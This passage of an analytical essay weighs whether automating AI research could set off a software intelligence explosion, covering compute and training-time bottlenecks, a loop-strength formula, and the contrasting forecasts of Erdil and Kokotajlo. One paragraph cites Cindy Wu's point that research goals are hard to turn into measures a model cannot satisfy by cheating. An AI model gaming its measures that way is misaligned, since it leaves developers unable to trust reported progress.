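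In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic that bottlenecks can be avoided. They estimate that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model is enough for a software intelligence explosion. They accept that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, but note that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need.

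Making experiments more efficient doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second model. An algorithm that makes experiments ten times as efficient also gives the best models ten times as much effective compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed thousandfold gain doesn't remove the bottleneck, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments might.

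### Time for training runs

Training a new generation of models can take months. If it takes four months, a developer that trains one generation at a time can finish at most three a year, however fast its researchers work.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can also shorten training. A developer whose methods become four times as efficient can train an equally good model in one month instead of four, but it can't also use the same gain to make that model better. Some improvements, such as better software around a model, need no new training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that limited chips and long training runs would both slow progress but might not prevent an explosion.

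The record so far can't show how much waiting for training runs to finish would slow research. Epoch AI found that developers had been making their training runs longer, which suggests that waiting wasn't yet their main problem. It would become one only if research got so fast that a model was out of date before its training finished.

### Judgement and the choice of goals

A researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Someone still has to decide which ideas are worth trying and what the results mean.

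In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said that research gets held up wherever models have worse judgement or can't check their own work. A model may write far more code than a person without making its user a hundred times as productive. Each new model removes some of these weaknesses, people are amazed for about a month, and then they notice the remaining ones. He found it hard to predict how many times this would repeat. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a scenario he thought unlikely, where models master everything people can put into a test but still do much worse outside it.

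*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research is unusually easy to score. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods developed for one measure have also worked elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on translation, and developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

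Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that he had skipped the hard part, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating, and then finding the data to train on. Patel's answer about data is the better supported. He and a student at Princeton compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than model design did. The main improvements in data were better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. If so, AI that can do AI research could probably make these improvements too.

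Patel's answer on goals is less complete. The measures he lists show whether a new method worked, but only after someone has run the experiment. A system with poor judgement about what to try could compensate by running many more experiments, but that would use more computing power. His solution to one bottleneck may therefore make computing power a bottleneck sooner.

He also concedes that current progress is narrow, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the result to be much more general. Cunningham and colleagues consider a different outcome, in which AI speeds up progress on the abilities needed for AI research while broader abilities lag because the data for them are missing. METR's evidence can't show which outcome is more likely,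 since it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats human judgement as a set of tasks that only people can do, which shrinks as AI improves. It models when AI labour can replace human labour fast enough to cause an explosion. It deliberately leaves out whether a shortage of computing power for training or experiments could prevent one, so an explosion that occurs in the model might still stall in practice for lack of chips.

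### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to judge the loop without predicting each bottleneck separately. It sustains itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

strength = return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of software on AI ability

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled every year. They put the effect of software on ability at about 6.5, on a scale based on Epoch AI's index. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%, more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% and rising, which is 60% of what the loop needs.

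The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and keeping the other inputs unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

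In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop cites the same model, but with Cunningham and colleagues' own figures, that model requires the loop to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The difference presumably comes mostly from the data. Naam argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to stay on trend. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

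METR's report appeared nearly six weeks later, and it is evidence against Naam's figure, though not against his conclusion. A loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds progress up. If staff and chips keep growing as before, and one ignores the extra help from larger training runs, the model implies that

eventual speed-up in software progress = 1 ÷ (1 − strength)

At Naam's loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, software progress would eventually be 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. At 0.6, it would be 2.5 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range. A doubling of overall progress, mostly due to AI, is therefore hard to reconcile with a loop as weak as Naam's, but it is about what we would expect from a stronger loop that still can't sustain itself.

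A strong loop may also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. By Amdahl's law, if two steps use equal resources, eliminating almost all of the resources used by one can at most double overall efficiency. Similarly, code that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can't become more than twice as efficient. During a spurt, a developer might see rapid acceleration and no bottleneck.

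### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at over 50%, a gap both agreed isn't huge. In odds, the estimates differ by a factor of at least four, so evidence four times as probable on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would raise Erdil's estimate to about 50%.

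Erdil said they differ mainly over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI researchers with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data keep finding better methods, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher probability.

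Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of training data, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median estimate for full automation, presumably of all work, is 2040.

Two people could agree about when AI research will be automated and still disagree widely about whether superhuman experts will arrive before 2029. Suppose both give a 70% chance that automation happens early enough. If one then gives an 80% chance that the feedback loop runs far enough to produce such experts by that date, and the other gives 25%, their overall probabilities are 56% and about 18%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much a forecast can depend on untested bottlenecks. Anthropic's acceleration happened while computing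 power was growing, so it doesn't show how far software could improve without more chips.

The trend could also bend because people choose to slow down, even if no input runs short, as happened with birth rates after 1963. Kokotajlo's forecast is conditional on nobody substantially slowing the AI companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that during METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

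### What would move them

Evidence about experimental compute should change Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates the most. Erdil would have reason to raise his if a developer's software kept improving at the faster pace while its supply of chips stopped growing, and Kokotajlo would have reason to lower his if adding more AI researchers achieved little without more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, as a cheap substitute for such an experiment, developers could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling the researchers may be too small a change. In the table above, it raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 47% at 2.58, and few managers could judge that difference. Ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 1.8 at the lower elasticity and 4.6 at the higher. That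 difference would be easier to judge, but managers would find such a large increase harder to imagine. Developers could also publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents, since outsiders have little or no data on this.

A second acceleration at OpenAI would count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI has already had its jump from reasoning models. Either that acceleration or AI systems making major contributions to training without human help would favour Kokotajlo somewhat.

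Kokotajlo's forecast also has a date. Suppose he gives full automation of AI research a 55% chance in 2027 and a 20% chance in 2028. If 2027 passes without it, the chance for 2028 rises to 44%, so an explosion before 2029 becomes less likely than not. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are less useful for deciding between the two forecasts. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online shop for PC games, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but Kokotajlo would presumably predict the same, since he expects superintelligence that year.

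Another year of Anthropic's index may not be enough to distinguish a steady trend from a compounding one. If the company stays at twice its old pace until October 2027, it will make two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If its pace doubles again over that period, it will make about 2.9 years' worth. METR's interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so these outcomes could be hard to tell apart if the next year's scores are similarly noisy.
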